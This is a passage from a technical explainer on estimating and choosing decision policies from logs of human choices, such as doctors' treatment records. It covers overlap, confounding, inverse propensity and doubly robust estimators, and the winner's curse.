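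The weighting formula still gives an estimate here, but the estimate can be badly wrong. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the formula leaves out the outcomes of untried actions, which amounts to scoring them as zero. If recovery is scored as 1 and failure as 0, the estimate for treating everybody is 0.24, as if no mild patient would recover with treatment. If recovery is scored as 0 and failure as −1, the estimate is −0.16 for treating everybody and −0.28 for treating only severe patients, so treating everybody now looks better. Changing the scale reverses the recommendation without any new evidence about mild patients.

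Searching for a good policy requires more overlap than evaluating a single one, because the learner needs overlap for every policy it considers. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that just one poorly supported policy among them can mislead the search, even with unlimited data.

The human must also choose different actions in cases with the same record. Taking every action often overall isn't enough, as Langford and colleagues prove with an example that has two actions and two equally common kinds of case. The old policy always takes action 0 in the first kind and action 1 in the second, so it takes each action half the time. The new policy does the reverse. Its value could be 0 or 1, and the old policy's log would be the same either way.

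The three assumptions rule out such pairs of worlds, but other assumptions can too. In *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) work out what any set of assumptions must do for a log to reveal the average effect of a treatment. Roughly, if two worlds allowed by the assumptions differ in the average outcome of an action, they must also differ in something the log records. For example, overlap fails completely if doctors treat everyone above a cut-off on some test and nobody below it. We could still estimate the average effect with suitable assumptions about how outcomes vary with the test score, but without any restrictions this is impossible in general.

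### Why do similar patients get different treatment?

Overlap requires that, among patients with the same record, the doctors treated some and not others. If the difference came from something the doctors saw that affects recovery but is missing from the log, unconfoundedness fails. A useful log of human decisions therefore needs choices that vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

Some economists have argued that this is implausible, because people who choose well base their choices on the outcomes they expect. Imbens calls this view "unduly narrow". He imagines firms deciding whether to adopt a new technology, each weighing the extra output against its own cost of adoption. Two firms that expect the same extra output may choose differently because their costs differ. If those costs are unrelated to anything else that affects output, comparing adopters with non-adopters gives a fair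 estimate of the technology's effect on output, even though every firm chose optimally. The same comparison would not be fair for profits, because profits depend on the costs that affected the choice.

The objection is stronger for doctors who care only about recovery, which is also what the log measures. If such doctors used only the record and always chose the best action, they would treat everyone with the same record alike, and there would be no overlap. If they also used private information, their choices would vary, but the variation would depend on facts that affect recovery and are missing from the log. The inconsistency that leads to fewer recoveries also makes a log informative, so the records of excellent doctors may be among the hardest to learn from.

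| Why similar patients got different treatment | Effect on the comparison | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift rota | Harmless | Sicker patients arrive at night, and the log omits the time |
| Doctors' habits | Harmless | Doctors who treat more also give better aftercare |
| Chance | Harmless | Busy days cause both hasty choices and worse care |
| Recorded randomisation | Harmless | The recorded probabilities are wrong |
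| Severity seen at the bedside | Harmful | The log records what the doctor saw |

Doctors' habits can create a lot of variation in the choices a log records. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) found very large differences in how often doctors order scans for a blood clot in the lungs, even for the same patient population.

Langford and colleagues show that even if each policy is a fixed habit, a system that rotates through several of them on a schedule unrelated to the cases lets us evaluate any policy that chooses which one to follow in each case. If one of the two doctors on alternate shifts treats everybody and the other treats nobody, following the first for severe patients and the second for mild ones gives 0.72, although neither doctor worked that way.

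Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for this kind of variation in 246,265 visits to a hospital emergency department. The team at the triage desk depends on when a patient arrives, and some teams' patients get more tests for heart attack than other teams' patients do. Different kinds of patients may come in at different times, so they compared shifts at the same hour and day of the week. Among the highest-risk patients arriving on a Monday evening, 19.9% got a test in the shifts that tested most, compared with 16.8% in the shifts that tested least.

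The same hospital also shows the harmful kind of variation. Doctors could see how patients looked, hear what they said and read their electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The researchers' main risk model had none of this information, but they did have ECGs for some patients. Adding these to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of those patients, including all the untested patients who had seemed to be in most danger. So some patients the doctors appeared to have overlooked were safer than the rest of the record suggested.

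Recorded randomisation is the safest source of variation. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, note that chatbots and recommendation systems already choose partly at random, so ordinary use produces many small experiments. To learn from them, the operator records one item the system could have shown but didn't, and its probability relative to the item shown. Given that the system showed one of these two items, it chose between them at random with known odds, so hidden facts about the user can't bias the comparison.

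### Recording more about each patient

Recording more variables can remove hidden confounding, but it can also reduce overlap. In the clinic with frail patients, adding frailty to the log would restore unconfoundedness and show that treatment does nothing for severe patients. But the propensity of treatment would change from 0.5 for all severe patients to 0.8 for robust patients and 0.2 for frail ones, and the estimate for treated frail patients would rest on 40 people. If the doctors had treated every robust patient and no frail ones, recording frailty would have removed the confounding but left no untreated robust patients or treated frail patients for comparison.

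*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyses this conflict. Each additional fact may turn a hidden confounder into a recorded one, but it also makes the human's choice easier to predict. In the extreme case, the record determines the choice completely. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) gives an example where the treatment is how strongly a text expresses some concept. Controlling for the whole text also fixes the treatment, which leaves no variation in the treatment to compare.

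D'Amour and colleagues study strict overlap, which requires every propensity to lie between some number η and 1 − η. Many estimators need this stronger condition to be reliable, because dividing by tiny propensities makes estimates unstable. The condition also limits how much treated and untreated patients can differ on average. Suppose the doctors treat half of all patients, and every propensity is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the log holds 100 unrelated facts about each patient, their results imply that the gap between the two groups' means, averaged across those facts, can be at most 0.27 standard deviations. With 10,000 unrelated facts, the limit is 0.027, so the two groups must have almost the same mean on most of what the log records.

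The restriction is milder if the facts largely repeat one another, or if the doctors' choices depend on only a few of them. In the second case, adding the remaining facts doesn't change the propensities. But those few facts must then account for all the confounding, which may be implausible for a doctor's decision.

Researchers disagree about how much of the record to use. According to *Outcome-Informed Weighting for Robust ATE Estimation* (2025), Rosenbaum and Rubin each recommended adjusting for everything recorded before treatment, while others prefer a narrower selection. Some favor using everything because nobody can be sure which facts are irrelevant. The rota is the clearest example of how this can backfire. If each doctor has fixed habits, adding the doctor's name to X turns every propensity into 0 or 1 and removes the harmless variation that made the log useful. D'Amour and colleagues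 endorse the general advice to leave out facts that affect the choice but have no other connection to the outcome.

Adjusting for an additional fact can even create confounding. Suppose the clinic phones patients before their visit if they are frail or their doctor is unusually keen on treatment. Among patients who got a call, those without a keen doctor must be frail. The called patients who do have a keen doctor get more treatment and are less likely to be frail, so treatment looks better than it is among called patients, even if frailty and keenness are unrelated among patients as a whole. Statisticians call this M-bias.

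### What the log can test

Overlap concerns only the recorded cases and actions, so the log provides evidence about it. Analysts usually check it by estimating the propensities and looking for values near 0 or 1. *A comparison of methods for estimating the average treatment effect* (2024) distinguishes patients who could never receive a treatment from patients who happened not to receive it in a limited sample. The two can look the same in a log. For example, if doctors treat 5% of patients with a certain record, a log with 30 such patients has about a one in five chance of containing no treated ones.

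Another way to check overlap is to train a model to predict the doctors' choices. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no model can be right more than 1 − η of the time. If a model correctly predicts 98% of decisions on new patients, η is at most about 0.02, and no more than a fifth of patients can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. Poor predictions don't show that overlap holds, because the model may be poor.

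Consistency is harder to test, because if two different doses are both logged as "treated", the log doesn't show the difference. Researchers can sometimes check whether one patient's treatment affects another's. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked whether a patient was less likely to get a heart test when the hospital had done many in the previous one to three days, and found no such effect. This is some evidence that patients weren't competing for tests, but a new policy of ordering far more tests could still hit a limit the hospital had never reached.

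Researchers cannot test unconfoundedness from the log, even with unlimited data. The original clinic and the clinic with frail patients have the same log, but the assumption holds in only one of them. Researchers can only collect indirect evidence. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that patients in high-testing and low-testing shifts were alike in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, and differed only slightly in predicted risk. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the patients were also alike in ways nobody recorded. It also supports only the comparison between shifts. Within a shift, the doctors still chose whom to test, and to judge those choices we would need to know what the doctors looked at and how much of it was logged.

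## How is the value of an untried policy estimated?

The two formulas for V(π), one averaging predicted outcomes and the other reweighting logged ones, are exact only if the averages in them are exact. An analyst with 1,000 patients has to estimate those averages and will make two kinds of error. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate over many logs of the same size from the same clinic. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one such log to the next, and its square root is the standard error. Mean squared error, the usual overall measure, is the variance plus the squared bias. The estimators below treat each case as a single decision, and methods for sequences of decisions build on them.

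### Predicting outcomes

The direct method fits a model μ̂(x,a) that predicts the outcome from the record and the action. It then averages the predictions for the actions the new policy would take:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|Xᵢ) μ̂(Xᵢ,a)

Here n is the number of cases. In the clinic, the simplest model is the table of four recovery rates, which gives an estimated value of 0.72 for treating only severe patients.

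The bias is the model's average error on the actions the new policy takes, E[Σₐ π(a|X)(μ̂(X,a) − μ(X,a))]. But the model learned mostly from the actions the human took. Strehl and colleagues imagine a log with a million examples of one action and a hundred of another. If the model has to trade off errors between the two, it will fit the common action well and the rare one badly, even if the new policy would mostly take the rare one.

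Suppose the clinic's analyst uses a linear regression that assumes treatment has the same effect on everybody. The fitted effect is +0.10, which lies between the true effects of −0.10 for mild patients and +0.30 for severe ones. The direct method then estimates a value of 0.66 for treating only severe patients and 0.72 for treating everybody. The true values are the other way round, and a larger log would not correct the error.

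For the clinic, the direct method's standard error is about 0.018 when the recovery rates come from the same 1,000 patients. Dudík and colleagues show that if the model comes from separate data, the variance depends only on how much its predictions vary between cases. That gives a standard error of 0.003, which is smaller because it leaves out the noise in the recovery rates.

### Reweighting outcomes

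Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no model of outcomes. It multiplies each logged outcome by the case's importance weight:

V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ = π(Aᵢ|Xᵢ) / ĥ(Aᵢ|Xᵢ)

ĥ is the analyst's figure for the human's propensity. If ĥ is right, the estimator has no bias. Otherwise the bias is E[Σₐ π(a|X) μ(X,a) (h(a|X)/ĥ(a|X) − 1)], so propensities that are too low make the policy look too good (if outcomes are never negative).

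For the policy of treating only severe patients, the weights are again 1.25 for the 384 untreated mild patients who recovered and 2 for the 120 treated severe patients who recovered. The policy's estimated value is 0.72.

The variance of the estimate is (E[w²Y²] − V(π)²)/n. In the log, w²Y² averages (1.25² × 384 + 2² × 120)/1,000 = 1.08, so the variance is (1.08 − 0.72²)/1,000 ≈ 0.00056. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.024.

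The clinic mainly needs to know whether the new policy beats the doctors, and we can estimate its gain over them more precisely than its value. We estimate the policy's value and the doctors' value from the same patients, so a lucky run of recoveries raises both estimates and partly cancels in the difference. The estimated gain is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Yᵢ, which is 0.072 with a standard error of 0.017, giving a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.11. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.028.

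The effective sample size, (Σᵢwᵢ)²/Σᵢwᵢ², is a common summary of the weights. It is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. In the clinic it is 1,000²/1,550, or about 645.

Large weights are the main weakness of IPS. If the doctors had treated only 2% of severe patients, with the same recovery rates, about 8 treated severe patients would represent all 400, each with a weight of 50. The standard error would rise to 0.11 and the effective sample size would fall to about 48. One more recovery among those eight would raise the estimate by 0.05.

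### Limiting the influence of large weights

Strehl and colleagues clip the weights by replacing ĥ in the denominator with the larger of ĥ and a threshold τ, so no weight can exceed 1/τ. If the propensities are correct and outcomes are never negative, the clipped estimate is on average at or below the true value. It is too low whenever the new policy takes actions with propensities below τ.

In the clinic with 2% treatment, a threshold of 0.1 lowers the eight large weights from 50 to 10. The standard error falls from 0.11 to 0.03, but the average estimate also falls, from 0.72 to 0.53, which makes the policy look worse than treating nobody. The standard error doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't measure bias.

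Self-normalised IPS divides by the total weight instead of the number of cases:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Suppose every patient recovers whatever the doctors do. Every policy then has a value of 1, but plain IPS returns the average weight, which is above or below 1 by luck. The self-normalised estimator returns exactly 1. It has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and its estimate never falls outside the range of the logged outcomes. In the original clinic, both estimators give 0.72, but the self-normalised one has a standard error of 0.018 instead of 0.024. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, recommended it because plain IPS can badly mislead a search over many policies, which is a separate problem from evaluating one.

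The self-normalised estimator can hide a lack of overlap. If the doctors never treated mild patients, its estimate for treating everybody would be 0.60, the recovery rate of treated severe patients. That number is plausible but contains no information about mild patients.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

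V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|Xᵢ) μ̂(Xᵢ,a) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ,Aᵢ)) ]

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the outcome model or the propensities are correct. To prove this, we assume that μ̂ and ĥ come from separate data and consider the cases with record x.

1. The human takes action a in a share h(a|x) of these cases, and by unconfoundedness their average outcome is μ(x,a).
2. The correction therefore averages Σₐ h(a|x) × (π(a|x)/ĥ(a|x)) × (μ(x,a) − μ̂(x,a)).
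3. Adding the predictions Σₐ π(a|x) μ̂(x,a) and subtracting the true value Σₐ π(a|x) μ(x,a) leaves the bias for this record:

Σₐ π(a|x) × (1 − h(a|x)/ĥ(a|x)) × (μ̂(x,a) − μ(x,a))

Each term in the bias contains the error in the propensity multiplied by the error in the prediction, so the bias is zero if either error is zero for every action the policy takes.

The table shows this for the policy of treating only severe patients, whose true value is 0.72. The wrong outcome model is the regression with the same treatment effect for everybody. In the wrong propensities, the probability of treating a severe patient is 0.25 instead of the true 0.5.

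| Outcome model | Propensities | Direct method | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The doubly robust estimate is the closest to the truth in the last row, but it won't always be. If the analyst had used 0.1 instead of 0.25, it would have been 0.88, further from the truth than the direct method's estimate. The estimator also doesn't correct for hidden confounders, because step 1 relies on unconfoundedness. In the version of the clinic where frail patients mostly went untreated, all three methods would give 0.72, but the true value would be 0.66.

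Dudík and colleagues also derive the variance. If the policy takes one definite action for each record and the propensities are right, then

n × variance = Var(μ) + E[σ²/h] + E[((1 − h)/h)(μ̂ − μ)²]

where every quantity refers to the action the policy takes and σ² is the variance of the outcome given the record and action. Plain IPS is the special case in which every prediction μ̂ is zero. In the clinic, the first two terms are 0.010 and 0.312. The third is 0.240 for IPS, 0.004 with the wrong regression and zero with a perfect model. So even the regression that ranked the policies in the wrong order cuts the standard error from 0.024 to 0.018 when it is used this way.

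No outcome model can remove the second term, which grows as the propensities shrink. For this reason, *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) warns that the doubly robust estimator's variance may become very large when overlap is weak. In the clinic that treats 2% of patients, the estimator's standard error would be 0.07 even with a perfect outcome model.

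### SWITCH and the limit on every estimator

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proposed using weights where they are small and predictions where they are large. Their SWITCH estimator has a threshold c:

V̂_SWITCH = (1/n) Σᵢ [ wᵢYᵢ 1(wᵢ ≤ c) + Σₐ π(a|Xᵢ) μ̂(Xᵢ,a) 1(w(Xᵢ,a) > c) ]

Here w(x,a) is the weight action a would have in a case with record x, and 1(...) equals 1 when the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. A threshold of zero gives the direct method, and an infinite threshold gives IPS. A variant, SWITCH-DR, uses the doubly robust estimator where the weights are small.

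The bias comes from the model's errors on actions with large weights, and the variance comes mostly from the small weights that remain. The estimator fails if the model is wrong about the actions the human rarely took, which are also the hardest to model. To be cautious, Wang and colleagues choose the c that minimizes the sum of the estimated variance and the largest squared bias the model could cause. In the clinic with 2% treatment, predicting the outcomes of all severe patients could shift the estimate by up to 0.4, for a squared bias of 0.16. The variance of IPS is only 0.012, so they would keep the weights. With 50 patients instead of 1,000, the variance would be 0.24 and they would switch to predictions. In tests on ten classification datasets converted into decision problems, SWITCH-DR did better than all the standard estimators.

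The same paper asks how accurate any estimator could be. Suppose we know only that the outcome's variance is at most σ²(x,a) and its mean lies between 0 and R(x,a). An estimator's worst-case error is its mean squared error under the least favourable outcomes within these limits. For a large enough log in which records never repeat exactly, every estimator has

worst-case mean squared error ≥ (E[w²σ²] + E[w²R²]) / (700n)

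where the averages are over the human's decisions. The first term is due to noise in individual outcomes. The second remains even if outcomes contain no noise at all, because without further assumptions one patient's outcome says nothing about a patient with a slightly different record.

The constant 700 makes the bound too loose to give useful numbers, but the bound still shows how the error depends on the weights. If σ and R are the same for every case, the bound is proportional to E[w²]/n, which is about one divided by the effective sample size. IPS and the doubly robust estimator both match the bound up to a constant factor, so no estimator can improve on their worst-case error by more than that factor.

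In practice an estimator can do better, because the worst case is rare. The clinic has only two possible records and hundreds of patients with each, so averaging removes the second term. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) studies the extreme case in which every record is the same. A form of SWITCH is then optimal up to a constant factor, while IPS may fall short unless the log is large. Wang and colleagues found that the doubly robust estimator easily beat IPS in experiments, even with a simple and imperfect outcome model.

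### When nobody recorded the propensities

Doctors don't write down the probability that they would have chosen differently. Even technology companies often fail to log it because, as Athey and colleagues explain, calculating it takes a lot of computation when there are many items to choose from. So the analyst has to estimate the propensities by training a model to predict the human's action from the record. In the clinic, this only means counting how often the doctors treated patients of each severity.

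Strehl and colleagues used this method on advertising logs and worked out what errors in the propensities do. For outcomes between 0 and 1, if every action the new policy takes has a true propensity of at least τ, the bias of their clipped estimator is at most

√E[maxₐ (h(a|X) − ĥ(a|X))²] / τ

To gauge how much errors in the propensities affect the weights, divide the typical error by the smallest propensity that matters. Each weight is one divided by the propensity, so the same error changes the weight more when the propensity is small. Estimating 0.49 when the truth is 0.50 changes the weight from 2 to 2.04, while estimating 0.01 when the truth is 0.02 doubles it from 50 to 100.

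*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested several estimators with deliberately wrong propensities. On one dataset, plain IPS had a mean squared error of 1.64, against 0.17 for the self-normalised version. The highest IPS estimate was above 20, although no outcome could exceed 1. With the right propensities, the two errors were similar, at 0.070 for plain IPS and 0.064 for the self-normalised version.

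Their own estimator normalises the weights among similar cases instead of across the whole log. In the clinic, this would mean normalising within each severity. If the analyst uses a propensity of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5 for severe patients, plain IPS gives 0.96 and ordinary self-normalisation gives 0.69. Normalising within severity gives the correct 0.72, because every treated severe patient has the same wrong weight and the error cancels. With wrong propensities, the estimator beat ordinary self-normalisation on six of seven datasets and tied on the other. It did worse in a test with continuous outcomes. When few cases are similar to one another, its estimate also moves towards the human's average outcome, which would hide a real difference between the two policies.

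Estimated propensities can be better than the true ones. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2018) explains this with a case in which every record is the same. Suppose the clinic's doctors flip a fair coin to decide whether to treat each of the 400 severe patients, and they end up treating 220, of whom 132 recover. With the true propensity of 0.5, the estimated recovery rate is (132/0.5)/400 = 0.66. Using the observed frequency of 0.55 corrects for the coin having selected more than half the patients, and gives (132/0.55)/400 = 0.60, the recovery rate among the treated.

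*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that IPS with propensities estimated by counting is identical to a doubly robust estimator whose outcome model is the average outcome for each record and action. In the clinic, estimating the propensities this way therefore reduces the standard error from 0.024 to 0.018. On a Japanese company's advertising log with 57,619 entries, Narita and colleagues obtained confidence intervals 7% to 34% narrower with estimated propensities than with the recorded ones.

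This benefit depends on estimating the propensities from the same cases they will reweight. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that propensities estimated this way often worked better than those estimated from a separate dataset. But a flexible model can overfit those cases. If it memorises every decision, it gives each logged action a propensity of 1. The estimate for treating only severe patients is then the 504 recoveries among patients whose treatment matched the policy, divided by 1,000, or 0.50. An outcome model that memorises every result is just as harmful, because the doubly robust correction is then zero for every patient and the estimate equals the direct method's.

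Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst splits the log into parts, fits the models on all but one part, applies them to the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. No patient's outcome then influences the prediction for that patient. Cross-fitting loses some of the benefit of estimating propensities from the same cases they are applied to, but this matters less for a doubly robust estimator. Zhou and colleagues show that if the estimator's outcome model is right, a richer propensity model doesn't reduce the estimator's variance in large samples.

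### Which estimator works best on real logs?

Testing an estimator properly requires a policy whose true value has been measured. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released logs from a Japanese fashion retailer that had run two recommendation policies side by side for a week, one that chose items at random and one that was a learning algorithm. They used the algorithm's log to estimate the random policy's click rate, which had been measured at 3.5 clicks per thousand. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in clicks per thousand.

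| Estimator | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| IPS | 1.90 | 0.49 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 1.64 | 0.51 |
| Doubly robust | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| SWITCH-DR | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 0.77 | 0.32 |

With 10,000 records, the direct method did much better than IPS because its variance was low. With 300,000 records it was the worst, because extra data doesn't remove bias. A doubly robust estimator that shrinks large weights did best with both amounts of data. In another run with 300,000 records, its error ranged from 0.25 to 0.96 depending on how much the weights were shrunk, and a rule that chose the amount automatically had an error of 0.32. On two smaller parts of the site, the direct method had the lowest error with 10,000 records.

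Several newer methods are designed to produce more precise estimates from the same log. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) combines estimators, weighting them by their variances and the correlations between their errors. On the retailer's menswear data, the combined confidence interval was 47% as wide as the doubly robust one, roughly what four times as much data would achieve. The gains on the other data were smaller. Adding the direct method to the combination sometimes made the result worse, because that method's intervals can be narrow and still miss the true value.

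Part of Jeunen's combination subtracts a constant β from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards, which gives the estimate β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(Yᵢ − β). In large samples, self-normalisation has the same variance as setting β to V(π), so the best β does at least as well. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) therefore argues for using this method instead of self-normalisation. In the clinic, the best β is 0.65, but the standard error is 0.018 with either method. The *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) is designed for estimated propensities and very large weighted outcomes, and replaces the ordinary average with one that extreme values affect less.

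Saito's and Jeunen's tests on the retailer's data used recorded propensities, which logs of human decisions lack, so plain inverse propensity scoring (IPS) is riskier for a hospital than it was in those tests. A cross-fitted doubly robust estimate is a better default, with a self-normalised estimate alongside it. If the two estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, at least one of the models is probably wrong.

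### Checking the weights and propensities

An analyst should report how the weights are distributed, including the largest weight and the share of the total that the largest few account for. In the clinic that treated 2% of its patients, eight patients out of 1,000 account for 40% of the total weight. That share shows how much the result depends on a few people, whose records someone could then check by hand.

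The effective sample size summarizes the same problem in one number, but it can be misleading when overlap is very poor. If the doctors treated only one in 10,000 severe patients, a log of 1,000 patients would probably contain no treated severe patients. Only the untreated mild patients would then have nonzero weights, each 1.25, and the effective sample size would be 480. That looks ten times better than the 48 in the clinic that treated 2% of severe patients, even though the log would contain no information about treating severe patients.

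The average weight reveals this problem. It should be close to 1 when the propensities are right and there is enough overlap, but here it is 0.6 because nobody represents the severe patients. The average weight also helps detect wrong propensities. Using 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5 for severe patients gives an average weight of 1.4, while the effective sample size of 496 still looks adequate.

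The propensities should also be calibrated, meaning that among patients with an estimated propensity of about 0.3, the doctors treated about 30%. The analyst should check this on patients whose data were not used to fit the model, and separately for each important group. A model that gives every patient a propensity of 0.32 is calibrated overall, because the doctors treated 32% of all patients, but it leads to a wrong IPS estimate of 0.94 for treating only severe patients. Checking mild and severe patients separately would show the error, because the doctors treated 20% of mild patients and 50% of severe ones.

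## How is a better policy chosen without being misled by chance?

An estimator that is unbiased for each policy can still overestimate the value of whichever policy has the highest estimate, a bias economists call the winner's curse. Suppose 20 policies are equally good, and their estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.02. The policy with the highest estimate will almost always have a positive error. The largest of 20 independent standard normal errors is 1.87 on average, so that policy's value is overestimated by about 1.87 × 0.02 = 0.037 on average. With a million policies, the figure would be about 0.10.

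The bias is usually smaller in practice because estimates from one log use the same patients, so their errors tend to be correlated. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would fall by half, to 0.019.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this bias from the risk of choosing the wrong policy. When all 20 policies are equally good, any choice is fine and only the forecast is wrong. If one policy were better than the rest by 0.02, it would have the highest estimate only about 23% of the time, so the analyst would usually choose an inferior policy and overestimate its value.

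### Testing the chosen policy on separate patients

An analyst can get an unbiased estimate of a policy's value by splitting the log, choosing the policy on one part and computing a weighted estimate on the other, provided the propensities are right. The luck that favored the policy in the first part doesn't carry over to the second. But each part has fewer patients, which makes both the choice and the estimate less precise.

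Splitting the data doesn't help if an outcome model makes the same mistake in both parts. The linear regression that assumed treatment has the same effect on everybody would overestimate the value of treating everybody in each half of the clinic's log. An analyst would choose that policy using the first half, then use the second half to estimate its value at 0.72, when the true value is 0.66. The estimated gain over the doctors would be 0.072, six times the real gain of 0.012.

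*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two relied on an outcome model to evaluate the policy. Bastani et al. prove that the bias from this method can be arbitrarily large even when the model predicts well on new data, the log is randomised and the analyst splits the sample. Flexible models can fail too, because they pull predictions towards zero or the average where data are scarce, and models fitted to either half of the log share these errors.

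One simulation of refugee placement in American cities used data designed so that no policy could beat random assignment. The standard model-based method still produced an estimated employment gain of around 60%. Earlier published estimates for real refugees ranged from 22% to 75%.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who produced one of those estimates, responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They re-evaluated their policy on real placements by a resettlement agency, using weights as well as a model. The table gives the estimated gains, in percentage points, over the employment rate of about 34% under the agency's own placements.

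| Estimator | Original data (95% interval) | Updated data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Self-normalised weights | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

The weighted estimates are mostly close to the model's, which suggests that the original gain was not just an artefact. But the intervals in the table range from no gain to a very large one. When the researchers pooled the smallest locations, the intervals for the original data excluded zero. The agency's staff had placed these refugees without regard to their expected employment, so their decisions were easier to improve on than those of people trying to maximise it.

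### Restricting the choice of policies

When there are fewer candidate policies, a poor one is less likely to look best by chance, but the best policy in a small class may be worse than the best policy overall. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) traces the modern study of this trade-off to Manski (2004), who considered how finely to divide people into groups before choosing a treatment for each. Manski's upper limit on regret has one term for the loss from grouping different people together and another for the loss from estimating each group's outcomes with limited data.

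In the clinic, a policy that ignores severity could lose up to 0.40, however large the log. It would lose that much if treatment always saved mild patients and always harmed severe ones. A policy that splits patients by severity avoids this loss, and by Manski's formula its estimation loss is at most 0.031. If the clinic had 100 equally common kinds of record, with five treated and five untreated patients for each, the limit would be 0.19.

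When there are too many records to handle each one separately, the analyst can restrict the form of the policy, for example to a cut-off on a weighted sum of recorded facts. The usual measure of such a class of policies is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases for which each possible pattern of treating and not treating matches some policy in the class. A cut-off on one test score has d = 1, the clinic's four policies have d = 2, and cut-offs on weighted sums of 20 facts have d = 21.

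Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) proved that when the propensities are known, the regret of the policy with the highest IPS estimate in the class shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n). Under this bound, choosing among policies based on weighted sums of 20 facts, instead of among the clinic's four policies, requires about ten times as many patients for the same guarantee. The analyst needs only a good enough comparison of the policies in the class, not an accurate estimate of the treatment effect for every record.

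Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, extended this result to logs with unknown propensities. They give each patient a score Γ̂, which is the doubly robust estimate for treating that patient minus the one for not treating. In the clinic, with the right models, a mild patient's score is 1.4 if treated and recovered, −3.6 if treated and not recovered, −0.35 if untreated and recovered, and 0.9 if untreated and not recovered. Individual scores are very noisy, but they average −0.10, the true effect for mild patients. The chosen policy maximises

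(1/n) Σᵢ (2π(Xᵢ) − 1) Γ̂ᵢ

where π(Xᵢ) is 1 if the policy treats patient i and 0 otherwise. A score therefore counts positively if the policy treats the patient and negatively if it doesn't. With cross-fitted scores and a large enough log, the bound is

expected regret ≤ C √( d S* (1 + ⌊log₄(S/S*)⌋) / n )

C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. S is the average squared score, and S* is the smallest variance of the signed scores (2π − 1)Γ among policies π in the class. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the rounded logarithm is usually zero. In the clinic, S* is about 1.1. If the doctors had treated only 2% of severe patients, S* would be 5.6, and the bound would more than double.

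The theorem also requires strict overlap, and outcome and propensity models that improve quickly enough as the log grows. For example, it is enough for the typical error of each model to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Athey and Wager do not give a value for C, so the bound shows how regret depends on the class, the noise and the sample size, but it can't be used to calculate a figure for a particular clinic.

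Low regret doesn't guarantee an improvement on the human, because even the best policy in the class may be worse than the human's.

For any particular clinic, regret can fall much faster than these worst-case bounds. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017) shows that regret can also fall faster than the standard error of the value estimate. In the clinic, the analyst's main risk is wrongly preferring to treat everybody, which would give a regret of 0.06. The chance of this mistake falls from about 1.4% with 1,000 patients to less than one in 100,000 with 4,000, while the standard error only halves.

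### Penalising uncertain estimates

A policy far from the human's has large weights and a noisy estimate, so it has more chance of winning by luck. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, subtract a penalty for this noise. For outcomes between 0 and 1, their method chooses the policy that maximises

V̂_clip(π) − λ √(V̂ar(π)/n)

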